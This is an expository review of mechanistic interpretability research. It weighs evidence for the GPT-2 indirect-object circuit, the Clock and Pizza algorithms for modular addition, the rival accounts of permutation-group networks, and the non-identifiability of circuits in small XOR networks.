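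The faithfulness percentage depends even on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100 per cent, but averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75 and 200, gives 137.5. Wang and colleagues used the first method, in which prompts where the circuit overshoots offset prompts where it falls short. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the per-prompt percentages spanned up to 50 percentage points, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit is therefore faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

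Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single right method, because the task a circuit must perform depends on the ablation. They demonstrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program. The program computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same in every text, so swapping in its activation from another text has no effect and the connection appears unnecessary. Setting the activation to zero removes that information and breaks the program. The correct circuit for this transformer therefore depends on which method is used.

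For GPT-2, replacing activations with averages supplies the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the name. With zeros, the circuit would also have to determine that a name should come next, so a different score would not contradict the 87 per cent. The variation between methods matters more for finding the circuit, since a different method might have led Wang and colleagues to include other connections and infer another algorithm. Miller and colleagues did not test the ablation of individual paths from input to output, which causal scrubbing uses, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

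### Statistical tests of the circuit

A faithfulness of 87 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing what other circuits would score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduces five statistical tests for circuits, three of which check for the properties of an ideal circuit.

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt. The circuit may win between 40 and 60 per cent of the time.
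- Independence: after an experimenter removes the circuit, the scores of the remaining network should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. Any dependence means that the remainder still contains information relevant to the task.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should have a larger effect than removing a connection from a random path that the experimenters have added to it. The connection has to beat 90 per cent of these additions.

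Two further tests compare the circuit with random ones. The circuit passes the sufficiency test if it reproduces the model's behavior better than random circuits of a chosen size. It passes the partial necessity test if removing it impairs that behavior more than removing a random circuit does.

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two came from transformers with hand-compiled programs and behaved as an ideal circuit should. The other four came from trained models. An induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit that completes variable names in Python code documentation passed only minimality. The indirect-object circuit failed all three tests, as did GPT-2 small's circuit for completing a range of years with a later date.

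The circuit's minimality failure is more informative than its equivalence failure. The equivalence test counts how often the model outscores the circuit, but not by how much, so a circuit that always scored 1 per cent below the model would fail. The indirect-object circuit was already known to score lower on average, so its failure on this test is no surprise. On minimality, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the circuit's connections with little effect on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had found every head necessary, but both results can be true because they tested heads, not connections, and first removed a set of other heads chosen for each head they tested.

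The comparison with random circuits was much more favourable. The indirect-object circuit reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections, which is hard to explain if Wang and colleagues had just picked a convenient group of heads. Removing it also did more damage than removing random circuits from the rest of the network.

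One result casts doubt on damage as a measure. Removing the entire model did less harm than removing the circuit alone when the replacement activations came from similar sentences with key words changed. This anomaly disappeared when the replacement activations were zeros. Shi and colleagues suspect that the test sentences caused it. They also note that passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no evidence of a problem, and they did not study how often it would miss one.

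### Sentences the algorithm cannot complete

The three-step algorithm gives no answer when both names appear twice, because step 2 discards them both. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this case on GPT-2 small in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They added "Mary was happy" to the example just before John gives the drink, and the model still preferred "Mary" about 89 per cent of the time. A second variant added another sentence about Mary, so that her name appeared three times.

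Wang and colleagues had tested similar sentences only on the full model. Nainani and colleagues also tested them on the circuit alone, and then on a version of the circuit with extra connections from the repeated occurrences of "Mary".

| Sentence | Full model | Original circuit | Original circuit / model | Extended circuit | Extended circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once, "John" twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | – | – |
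| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 | 0.77 |
| "Mary" three times, "John" twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

The original circuit almost always chose correctly on the new sentences, although it should have failed, and it favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full model did. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The circuit includes a connection from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads, but none from the second "Mary", because her name never occurred twice in the original sentences. Running the circuit alone therefore removes the information that "Mary" is repeated, and the S-inhibition heads receive a signal to suppress only "John". In effect, the experimenter supplies the answer by choosing which word's connections to keep. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the label for the subject's second occurrence. The choice does no harm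 on the original sentences, where only "John" is repeated.

One S-inhibition head divided its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but strongly favoured "John" in the isolated circuit. A high score for an isolated circuit is therefore not always evidence that the full model works the same way.

Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the new sentences. They found the same 26 heads in the same roles, and no new ones. The original circuit has 110 connections. The circuit for sentences that name Mary twice needs 10 more, and the one for sentences that name her three times needs 20 more. All the added connections carry information about her repeated name. They lower the circuit's performance on the task, bringing it closer to the model's.

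The heads therefore work on more sentences than the algorithm does. On the new sentences they detect both repeated names, and something else determines which one the model suppresses. Nainani and colleagues found that the order of the names is part of the answer. The model did better when the indirect object came first, and one previous-token head attended mostly to whichever name appeared first. Two S-inhibition heads also attended mainly to the second "John", even in the full model. This helps to explain why the full model usually succeeds, but it is still unknown why these heads attend more to "John".

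### Error bounds and extraction choices

Two papers from July 2026 address separate weaknesses in this kind of evidence. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) deals with the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of prompts. Researchers often watch a score as results come in and stop when it looks good, which makes ordinary error margins too narrow. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are error margins that remain valid however often someone checks the results.

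He applied them to activation patching on the indirect-object task, with activations copied from a normal sentence into a run on an altered one. For each pair of sentences he computed:

recovery = (patched score − altered score) / (normal score − altered score)

Recovery scores below 0 count as 0, and those above 1 count as 1. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads had average recoveries between 0.959 and 0.972. With 2,000 samples, a standard formula gives a margin of error of about 0.03 if the researcher fixes the number of samples in advance. The margin widens to 0.07 if the researcher can check the results continuously as samples come in. A newer method uses the low variance of the scores to reduce it to about 0.005. With that method, Asiaee needed 357 samples to certify that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 95 per cent.

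These results show less about the mechanism than the narrow margins might suggest. The three name movers alone recovered 96 per cent, but copying their activations from the normal sentence also copies the results of all the earlier computation. The high score therefore shows that the answer passes through these heads, but little about how the model finds it. Capping each value at 1 also hides overshooting of the kind that Miller and colleagues found. Asiaee says that his method certifies an estimate for a stated metric and set of interventions, but cannot establish that the metric captures the true mechanism. In a network that reads handwritten digits, he found that one simplified version agreed with the original 98 per cent of the time when he swapped a tenth of its internal values between images, but only 56 per cent of the time when he swapped half.

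Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, examine how choices of method affect circuit claims, a problem that a larger sample cannot fix. They mention that in the indirect-object task, for example, swapping the two names and altering the template can make different heads appear necessary. For their experiments, they trained transformers to choose the next step in simple logical proofs, a task whose rules they controlled. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one that had 75 per cent of its weights held at zero.

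The two models' ten highest-scoring heads overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties in score, but the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random. Overlap between groups of connections was also low, sometimes close to chance. Other conclusions, such as which training conditions produced larger circuits, were more stable. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers state which circuit they extracted, how they extracted it and how they compared it with others.

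Their result is a reason for caution about the overlap that Nainani and colleagues reported. All 26 heads recurred, but that comparison used one model and the same procedure that had found the original circuit. It supports the claim that GPT-2 small reuses these heads, but it does not show that another extraction method would select the same ones. Sheng and Fu also cite work that found several structurally different circuits for one task, each faithful to the model. Researchers can check exhaustively for such alternatives only in very small networks.

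### Present standing

No result so far refutes the claim that these heads produce much of GPT-2's preference for one name over the other. Path patching on the new sentences identified the same heads, and much larger random circuits reproduce the model's behavior less well. The account of the negative heads now includes copy suppression, which explains why they lower the right answer's logit and does not contradict the original description.

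The three-step algorithm applies to fewer sentences than its wording suggests. It is still a reasonable summary of how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object when only the subject's name occurs twice. It is false as a general account, because the model usually succeeds on sentences for which the algorithm gives no answer.

The evidence also counts against treating the circuit as complete and minimal, even for the original sentences. Wang and colleagues themselves reported large gaps in completeness, so the later tests count mainly against using the circuit as a known right answer, for example to grade automatic methods. The 87 per cent figure is a valid measurement of one circuit under one kind of ablation, and it means little without those details.

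Researchers still use the circuit as a reference point. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task partly because its findings about the model's mistakes could be compared with an existing account. It counts 79.7 per cent of GPT-2 small's answers as correct, far below the 99.3 per cent that Wang and colleagues reported. The two figures are compatible if, for the lower one, an answer was marked wrong whenever the model ranked some other word above both names. The circuit was not meant to explain mistakes of that sort.

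Because the circuit is so well known, an AI system tested on interpretability research may name the right heads by repeating what it has read, so its agreement with the published circuit is not independent evidence for it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the circuit by listing heads and attributing them to earlier publications. The answer credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. It also describes the S-inhibition heads as lowering John's logit directly, whereas Wang and colleagues found that they act on the name movers' attention.

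## Modular addition and group multiplication: rival explanations of small networks

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Researchers have trained small networks on it, and on the related task of combining two rearrangements of a few objects. These networks are much easier to check than GPT-2, because mathematicians understand the tasks completely and researchers can test every possible input. Even so, similar networks turned out to learn different algorithms for modular addition, and two groups gave conflicting explanations of the same kind of network trained on rearrangements. A third group later found a structure that accounts for both sets of observations, though only in about half of the networks it trained.

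### Adding numbers with waves

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113, where 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They concluded that the network places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by rotating.

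Suppose the numbers run from 0 to P − 1, where P is prime. The network uses an angle w = 2πk/P, where the frequency k is a whole number smaller than P. It works as follows.

1. It looks up cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the number a, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for b.
2. It combines them using two trigonometric identities:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
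   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For every possible answer c, it adds cos(w(a + b − c)) to the logit. Another identity gives this value as cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. In step 3, this happens only when c is the right answer.

For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. With k = 1, the angle w is a seventh of a turn, so 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is at (−0.90, −0.43). Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 and a sine of (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. These are the coordinates of 2. Step 3 then gives these scores, with a second frequency for comparison.

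| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Both waves peak at 2 and partly cancel elsewhere, so the right answer's lead grows from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 numbers, one frequency would give a lead of only about 0.0015. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

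They gave four kinds of evidence.

- Periodic structure: the embeddings (the lists of numbers that the network looks up for its inputs), attention heads, neurons and logits all vary in waves as the inputs change. Only six frequencies are sizeable in the embeddings, and the rest of the network relies on five of them.
- Weights: the map from neurons to logits consists almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. Reading the neurons along the ten matching directions gives cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), with 93 to 98 per cent of the variance explained.
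- Single neurons: 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a formula built from the sines and cosines of one frequency.
- Ablation: removing any key frequency from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70 per cent.

The ablation result is unusually good evidence of completeness. In GPT-2, isolating a proposed circuit left a gap that researchers had to explain, but here, removing everything the explanation omitted improved the network's performance. The evidence for step 2 is less exact. It shows that the neurons contain the sums of angles, but the account of how heads and neurons multiply the coordinates relies on approximate formulas.

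The explanation also helped Nanda and colleagues study grokking, in which a network learns its training examples early but answers unseen ones correctly only much later. Here the delay was around 10,000 passes through the training data. The researchers tracked the loss the network would have had using only the key frequencies, and this loss began to fall well before performance on unseen pairs improved. They concluded that the network builds the general algorithm gradually, and that the sudden improvement comes later, as it discards memorised answers. The measure cannot forecast grokking, because calculating it requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses.

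### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this algorithm the Clock and describe a rival, the Pizza. They trained networks to add modulo 59, including a standard one-layer transformer and another network whose attention heads always weighted both numbers equally. The difference matters because the Clock has to multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. A standard attention head can do this because it multiplies values by attention weights that depend on the inputs, but a head with fixed attention cannot.

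The network with fixed attention also placed the numbers on circles, then used the midpoint between the two points. The pairs 5 and 4, 6 and 3, and 1 and 1 all add up to 2 on a seven-number circle, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. Every possible answer has its own line, so the circle divides into slices. The network can find the right slice using only absolute values, which are easy to build from neurons that replace negative totals with zero.

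For one frequency, the two algorithms give these logits:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock and the Pizza both give the right answer the highest score, but the Pizza's score for it is lower when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre. In the seven-number example with k = 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3, while the Pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 and only 0.22 for 6 + 3.

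Zhong and colleagues used this distinction to tell the algorithms apart. They measured how much the right answer's logit varied for reasons other than the difference between the inputs, on a scale where 0 means that the difference explains all the variation. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85. They also compared the effects of nudging each input's embedding. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two points, so nudging either input should have the same effect. The similarity of the two effects was 99 per cent in the fixed-attention network and 33 per cent in the standard one.

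Finally, they removed all but one circle from the fixed-attention network and compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained more than 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The formulas share a factor, so the wrong one still fits fairly well, and a researcher who had tried only the Clock formula might have accepted it and treated the unexplained variance as noise. With one circle, the network was right on 32.8 per cent of inputs and failed completely at certain differences between the two inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it reached 91.4 per cent. The full network therefore combines several imperfect Pizza circuits that are weak on different inputs.

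The Clock network also had an anomaly when it was down to one circle. The logit of the right answer varied with the sum a + b, although the formula predicts that it stays constant. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the last step works imperfectly on a single circle.

To see when each algorithm appears, they trained networks whose attention mixed the standard and fixed kinds. As the share of standard attention rose, the networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched at a higher share, perhaps because extra width helps the neurons more than the attention heads. Some networks near the boundary may use the Clock on one circle and the Pizza on another.

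Many networks used neither algorithm. Embeddings formed circles in only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and in 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The other networks arranged the numbers along lines or in more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for future study. The threshold for a circle was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have nearly circular embeddings. Even so, the Clock explains particular networks and does not hold for modular addition in general.

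### Permutations, subgroups and cosets

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members to get a member of the set. One member must change nothing when combined with any other, every member must have an inverse that undoes it, and when several members are combined in a row, the result must not depend on which neighbouring pair is combined first. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects, called permutations, also form a group, S₅. Combining two permutations means doing one and then the other, and unlike in addition, the order can change the result.

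A subgroup is a smaller set of members that is itself a group. The 24 permutations that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup of S₅, because doing two of them in a row still leaves object 1 in place. A subgroup divides the whole group into sets of equal size called cosets. Sorting all 120 permutations by where they send object 1 gives five cosets of 24. Sorting them by which object they bring to place 5 gives a different five cosets of 24. The even permutations, which are made up of an even number of swaps, form another subgroup. Its two cosets are the 60 even permutations and the 60 odd ones.

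The networks in this dispute looked up a list of numbers for each of two permutations, passed the lists through one layer of neurons, and produced a logit for each of the 120 possible results. They had no attention heads. The tokens for the permutations were arbitrary, so the networks had to learn any structure from examples.

### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a three-step algorithm in which the networks multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members. For modular addition, the matrix for a number can be a rotation, built from the same sines and cosines that Nanda and colleagues found.

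1. Look up the matrices for a and b.
2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix for the combination ab.
3. For every possible answer c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c, and use the trace as the score. The trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal, and it is largest for the matrix that changes nothing, so the right answer scores highest.

For modular addition the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), which makes the Clock's score a special case.

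Irreducible representations are the basic ones into which others can be broken down. The main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied used only two of those for S₅. The sign representation assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones, and the standard representation assigns each permutation a four-by-four matrix. Traces from these two explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits, and using the traces alone lowered the loss by 70 per cent. The neurons fell into separate clusters for each representation. The researchers could recover the matrix for ab from the neurons almost exactly, and ablating the directions that held the standard matrix for ab destroyed performance.

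These results are strong evidence that the network contains information equivalent to the matrix for ab and uses it. They don't show that the network obtained the matrix by multiplication, since any method of finding ab might produce the same pattern in the neurons. Chughtai and colleagues described in detail how neurons could multiply the single numbers of the sign representation, but not how they could multiply larger matrices.

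They also tested the universality claim from *Zoom In*. Networks trained on seven groups all appeared to use the algorithm, but networks that differed only in their random starting point learned different representations, and different numbers of them. Across 50 networks trained on S₅, the standard representation appeared much more often than another with matrices of the same size, which was puzzling because the rarer one performs better for the same total weight.

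Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and disagreed with the earlier explanation. They found that the input each neuron received from the permutations took only a few values and was constant within each coset of some subgroup. More than 99 per cent of neurons showed this tendency across 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆.

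For example, such a neuron could help determine whether the combined permutation takes object 1 to place 5. The first permutation moves object 1 to some intermediate place, and the second moves the contents of some place to place 5. Object 1 ends at place 5 only if those two places are the same. If we give the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the neuron adds the value of the place where object 1 went and subtracts the value of the place whose contents move to place 5.

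- If object 1 went to the second place and the second permutation moves the contents of the second place to place 5, the total is 2 − 2 = 0, and the neuron is silent.
- If the contents of the fourth place move to place 5 instead, the total is 2 − (−2) = 4. The neuron fires, which shows that object 1 does not end at place 5.

The neuron is also inactive when the total is negative, so it sometimes fails to detect a mismatch. Stander and colleagues proposed that other neurons with different values, such as the same numbers with opposite signs, make up for this. The answers to all 25 questions of the form "does object i end in place j?" together identify the permutation.

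Both accounts predict nearly the same logits. In the standard representation, the trace for a possible answer c is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. A network that counts how many cosets ab and c share would produce the same scores. The logits therefore could not distinguish the two accounts, although Chughtai and colleagues had treated them as one line of evidence for matrix multiplication.

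Stander and colleagues then intervened on the network. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution should stop the totals from cancelling, and it reduced accuracy to zero. Reversing both signs should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. They also made the neurons output the absolute value of their totals. This should help if neurons only need to distinguish zero from other values, and the loss did fall. The matrix account does not predict this improvement. They also found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the one-number sign representation.

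### One circuit behind both accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both groups had missed. In these networks, the matrices of a representation rearrange a small fixed set of vectors. The standard representation has five such vectors, one for each object, and each permutation's matrix rearranges them as the permutation rearranges the objects. Wu and colleagues call such a set a ρ-set, after the usual symbol for a representation. A neuron whose values come from a ρ-set belongs to one representation and is constant on cosets, so both groups had described real properties of the neurons. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's response to one of its inputs has both properties exactly when it comes from a ρ-set.

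Their account also explains how the neurons combine. In the ideal circuit for the standard representation, 25 neurons cover all 25 questions, and they all use the same five numbers for the five places. When a neuron fires, it counts against every answer that sends that neuron's object to that neuron's final place.

A wrong answer might exchange the final places of two objects that the first permutation had moved to places 4 and 2. One of the neurons that could count against this answer receives 4 − 2 = 2 and fires, and another receives 2 − 4 = −2 and does not. For any wrong answer, the five differences are between the same five numbers in two different orders. They add up to zero without all being zero, so at least one is positive and at least one neuron counts against the answer. For the right answer, all five differences are zero, so no neuron counts against it.

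The argument works only if the set of neurons is complete and the numbering is shared. Under those conditions, the right answer also scores highest by the same margin for every pair of permutations.

The ρ-sets also explain why networks learn some representations more often than others. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has five vectors and needs 5 × 5 = 25 neurons, while the smallest for its rarer counterpart has ten and needs 100. Across all the representations of S₅, the order of popularity that Chughtai and colleagues reported matches the order of smallest ρ-set size, with the most popular having the smallest sets.

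| Account | Observations it explains | Observations it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | Each neuron uses one representation; the logits follow traces; modular addition fits the same scheme | Neurons are constant on cosets; absolute values lower the loss; one four-by-four representation is more common than the other |
| Cosets | Neurons take few values; sign reversals and absolute values have the predicted effects; the logits follow traces | Each neuron uses one representation, although a pattern that is constant on cosets usually mixes several; the choice of values and output weights |
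| ρ-sets | Both properties of single neurons; why the right answer wins; which representations are common | How roughly half of the trained networks work |

Wu and colleagues also found a weakness in the earlier interventions. They repeated them on a network to which the coset explanation could not apply, and the results still favored that explanation. The original results were some evidence for the coset explanation, because the interventions could have refuted it, but a network that works differently could produce similar results.

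### Scoring explanations by the guarantees they give

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts using a method from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The method assumes that anyone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. A compact proof is a computation that uses an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy. It scores well if the guarantee is close to the true accuracy and the proof requires little computation.

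A compact proof must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so it assigns the worst possible values to everything the explanation leaves out. Causal scrubbing instead replaces those parts with values from another text.

Gross and colleagues tried the method on 151 small transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They proposed that a single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to. They wrote 102 kinds of proof that used this explanation to different degrees. Four of them show the trade-off.

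| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's main paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid checking cases | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for combining bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

Using more of the explanation meant the proofs needed far less computation, but it weakened the guarantee because the explanation was not exactly true of the networks. For a given kind of proof, guarantees tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, which supports using guarantees to measure faithfulness. But omitting one technique halved the guarantee for about the same amount of computation, so the guarantee also depends on the proof writer's skill.

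An explanation may leave small errors in several components. In the real network these mostly cancel, but a proof must allow for them adding up unless it shows why they cancel. Gross and colleagues found that this total could be orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, compact proofs may fail on larger networks even when the explanation of the network is good.

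### Guarantees for the permutation networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. For each network they built an idealised copy that followed the ρ-set explanation exactly, then calculated how far the real network's logits could differ from the copy's. If the right answer's logit is 5 higher than any other in the copy, and the differences can reduce that margin by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer. The copy's margin is the same for every pair of permutations, so running the copy once is enough to find it.

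Testing every input took 2.20 seconds on average, and the ρ-set proof took 0.75 seconds. The ρ-set proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. A proof based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues could not obtain a useful guarantee from the matrix account either, because it treats the multiplication step as a black box.

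Wu and colleagues found that in many of the networks without a guarantee, the neurons did not share one numbering or some required neurons were missing. Networks without a shared numbering also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests training had reached a poorer solution. In the 55 networks with neither fault, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent. All 100 networks had both properties from the earlier accounts, so tests of single neurons would not have revealed that half of them worked differently.

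A failed guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Someone has to translate each explanation into a proof, and the proof Wu and colleagues wrote for the coset explanation may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. They also had more reason to find a good translation for their own explanation than for its rivals. A successful guarantee doesn't have this problem, because a valid proof holds whoever wrote it. But even a high guarantee shows only that the network is close enough to the idealised copy to give the same answers.

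The ρ-set account is therefore well supported for the networks with tight guarantees and false for the rest. The coset account remains correct about single neurons. The networks multiply matrices only in the sense that they arrive at the matrix for ab. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites the dispute as a reason to audit interpretability research. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple.

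### Later work on modular addition

Research since the Clock and the Pizza has looked for what different networks have in common. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time and update an internal state, also learn modular addition using a few waves. The use of waves is therefore not limited to transformers and simple layered networks.

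Networks vary in how many frequencies they use. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier studies found about n/2, where n is the modulus, in networks with one hidden layer and no attention, and far fewer in one-layer transformers. The paper claims that a single abstract algorithm underlies this variety. This need not contradict Zhong and colleagues. The Clock and the Pizza both place numbers on circles and both give their highest score where cos(w(a + b − c)) peaks, so they count as one algorithm if the description leaves out how the network combines the two points. But predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires treating them as different algorithms.

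Later work also examined the steps that the early accounts left vague. Wu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Yip and others, which found that the neurons in a modular addition network can be understood as approximating an integral, as one estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin strips. Yip and others used this to calculate limits on the network's error with much less computation than testing every input would take.

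*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how a two-layer network turns its waves into exact answers, and why training finds those waves from a random start. It attributes their emergence to a lottery-ticket mechanism, in which some parts of a network come to dominate because of their random starting values. It uses the same theory to explain grokking, which Nanda and colleagues had traced by measurement. The theory covers only two-layer networks trained on this task, so it does not establish how large language models add.

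## An XOR network: many explanations that pass the same tests

XOR, or "exclusive or", is a logic function that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network that computes XOR can be small enough for researchers to list and test every possible circuit. In 2025 Méloux and others did this with networks trained on simple logic functions, and found that many incompatible explanations met the usual criteria for a good one. Researchers call this problem non-identifiability.

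### Two ways to search

Méloux and others distinguish two strategies. In the first, a researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets its parts, as Wang and colleagues did with the indirect-object circuit. In the second, the researcher proposes an algorithm and then looks for the part of the network that carries it out. In each strategy, two steps could have more than one answer, and Méloux and others found more than one at all four.

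- Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour.
- A single circuit had several interpretations.
- Several algorithms fitted the same network.
- A single algorithm fitted in several places.

A network built by hand shows how this can happen. It has inputs x and y and four neurons, each of which replaces a negative total with zero. N1 computes x − y, N2 computes y − x, N3 computes x + y, and N4 computes x + y − 1. The network computes N1 + N2 + N3 − 2 × N4 and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5.

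| x, y | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Four neurons form 16 possible sets, counting the empty one. If an experimenter keeps one set and ablates the other neurons to zero, six of the 16 sets still give the right answer to all four inputs. The two smallest, {N1, N2} and {N3, N4}, share no neurons. The first suggests that the network checks whether x is on without y or y without x, and the second that it checks whether at least one input is on and then rules out the case where both are. A researcher who started from either algorithm could find neurons that carry it out.

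Even {N1, N2} has more than one interpretation. Its last step could be OR, which gives 1 if either or both neurons are active, or another XOR. No input activates both neurons, so the two interpretations predict the same answer on every input. An experimenter could distinguish them by setting both neurons to 1. The isolated circuit's result is then 2 and its answer is 1, as OR predicts.

Choosing the smallest circuit does not solve the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that after selecting for both faithfulness and minimality, the exhaustive searches still left many incompatible circuits. The searches also found explanations for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "activity" that predicted emotional scenes,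 because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons.

Larger networks allow more candidate explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that when the evidence does not determine which explanation is right, a larger and more complex set of candidates raises the chance of picking a spurious one that happens to fit.

### Two sufficient paths

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which proposes treating interpretability as statistical inference, gives an even simpler example. An input X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Two nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is A OR B. As with the two attention heads in the toy bracket model, either node is enough without the other.

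The possible circuits are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty set. To measure faithfulness, the experimenter sets every node outside the circuit to 0 and compares the output with the full network's. With only A left, Y equals A, which equals X, so the error is zero. The error is also zero for {B}, by the same reasoning, and for {A, B}, which leaves nothing out. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong whenever X is 1, and its error is p.

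Suppose the experimenter now prefers the circuit with the fewest nodes. That eliminates {A, B}, the only one that describes both paths, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. No other preference that treats the two nodes alike can break this tie, because exchanging A and B leaves the network exactly as it was. (The minimality test of Wang and colleagues would keep both nodes, as it kept both heads in the bracket model.)

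Interventions on single nodes do separate the candidates. A circuit that omits a node predicts that changing it will have no effect.

| Input and intervention | Full network | {A} predicts | {B} predicts | {A, B} predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1, none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 0, set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

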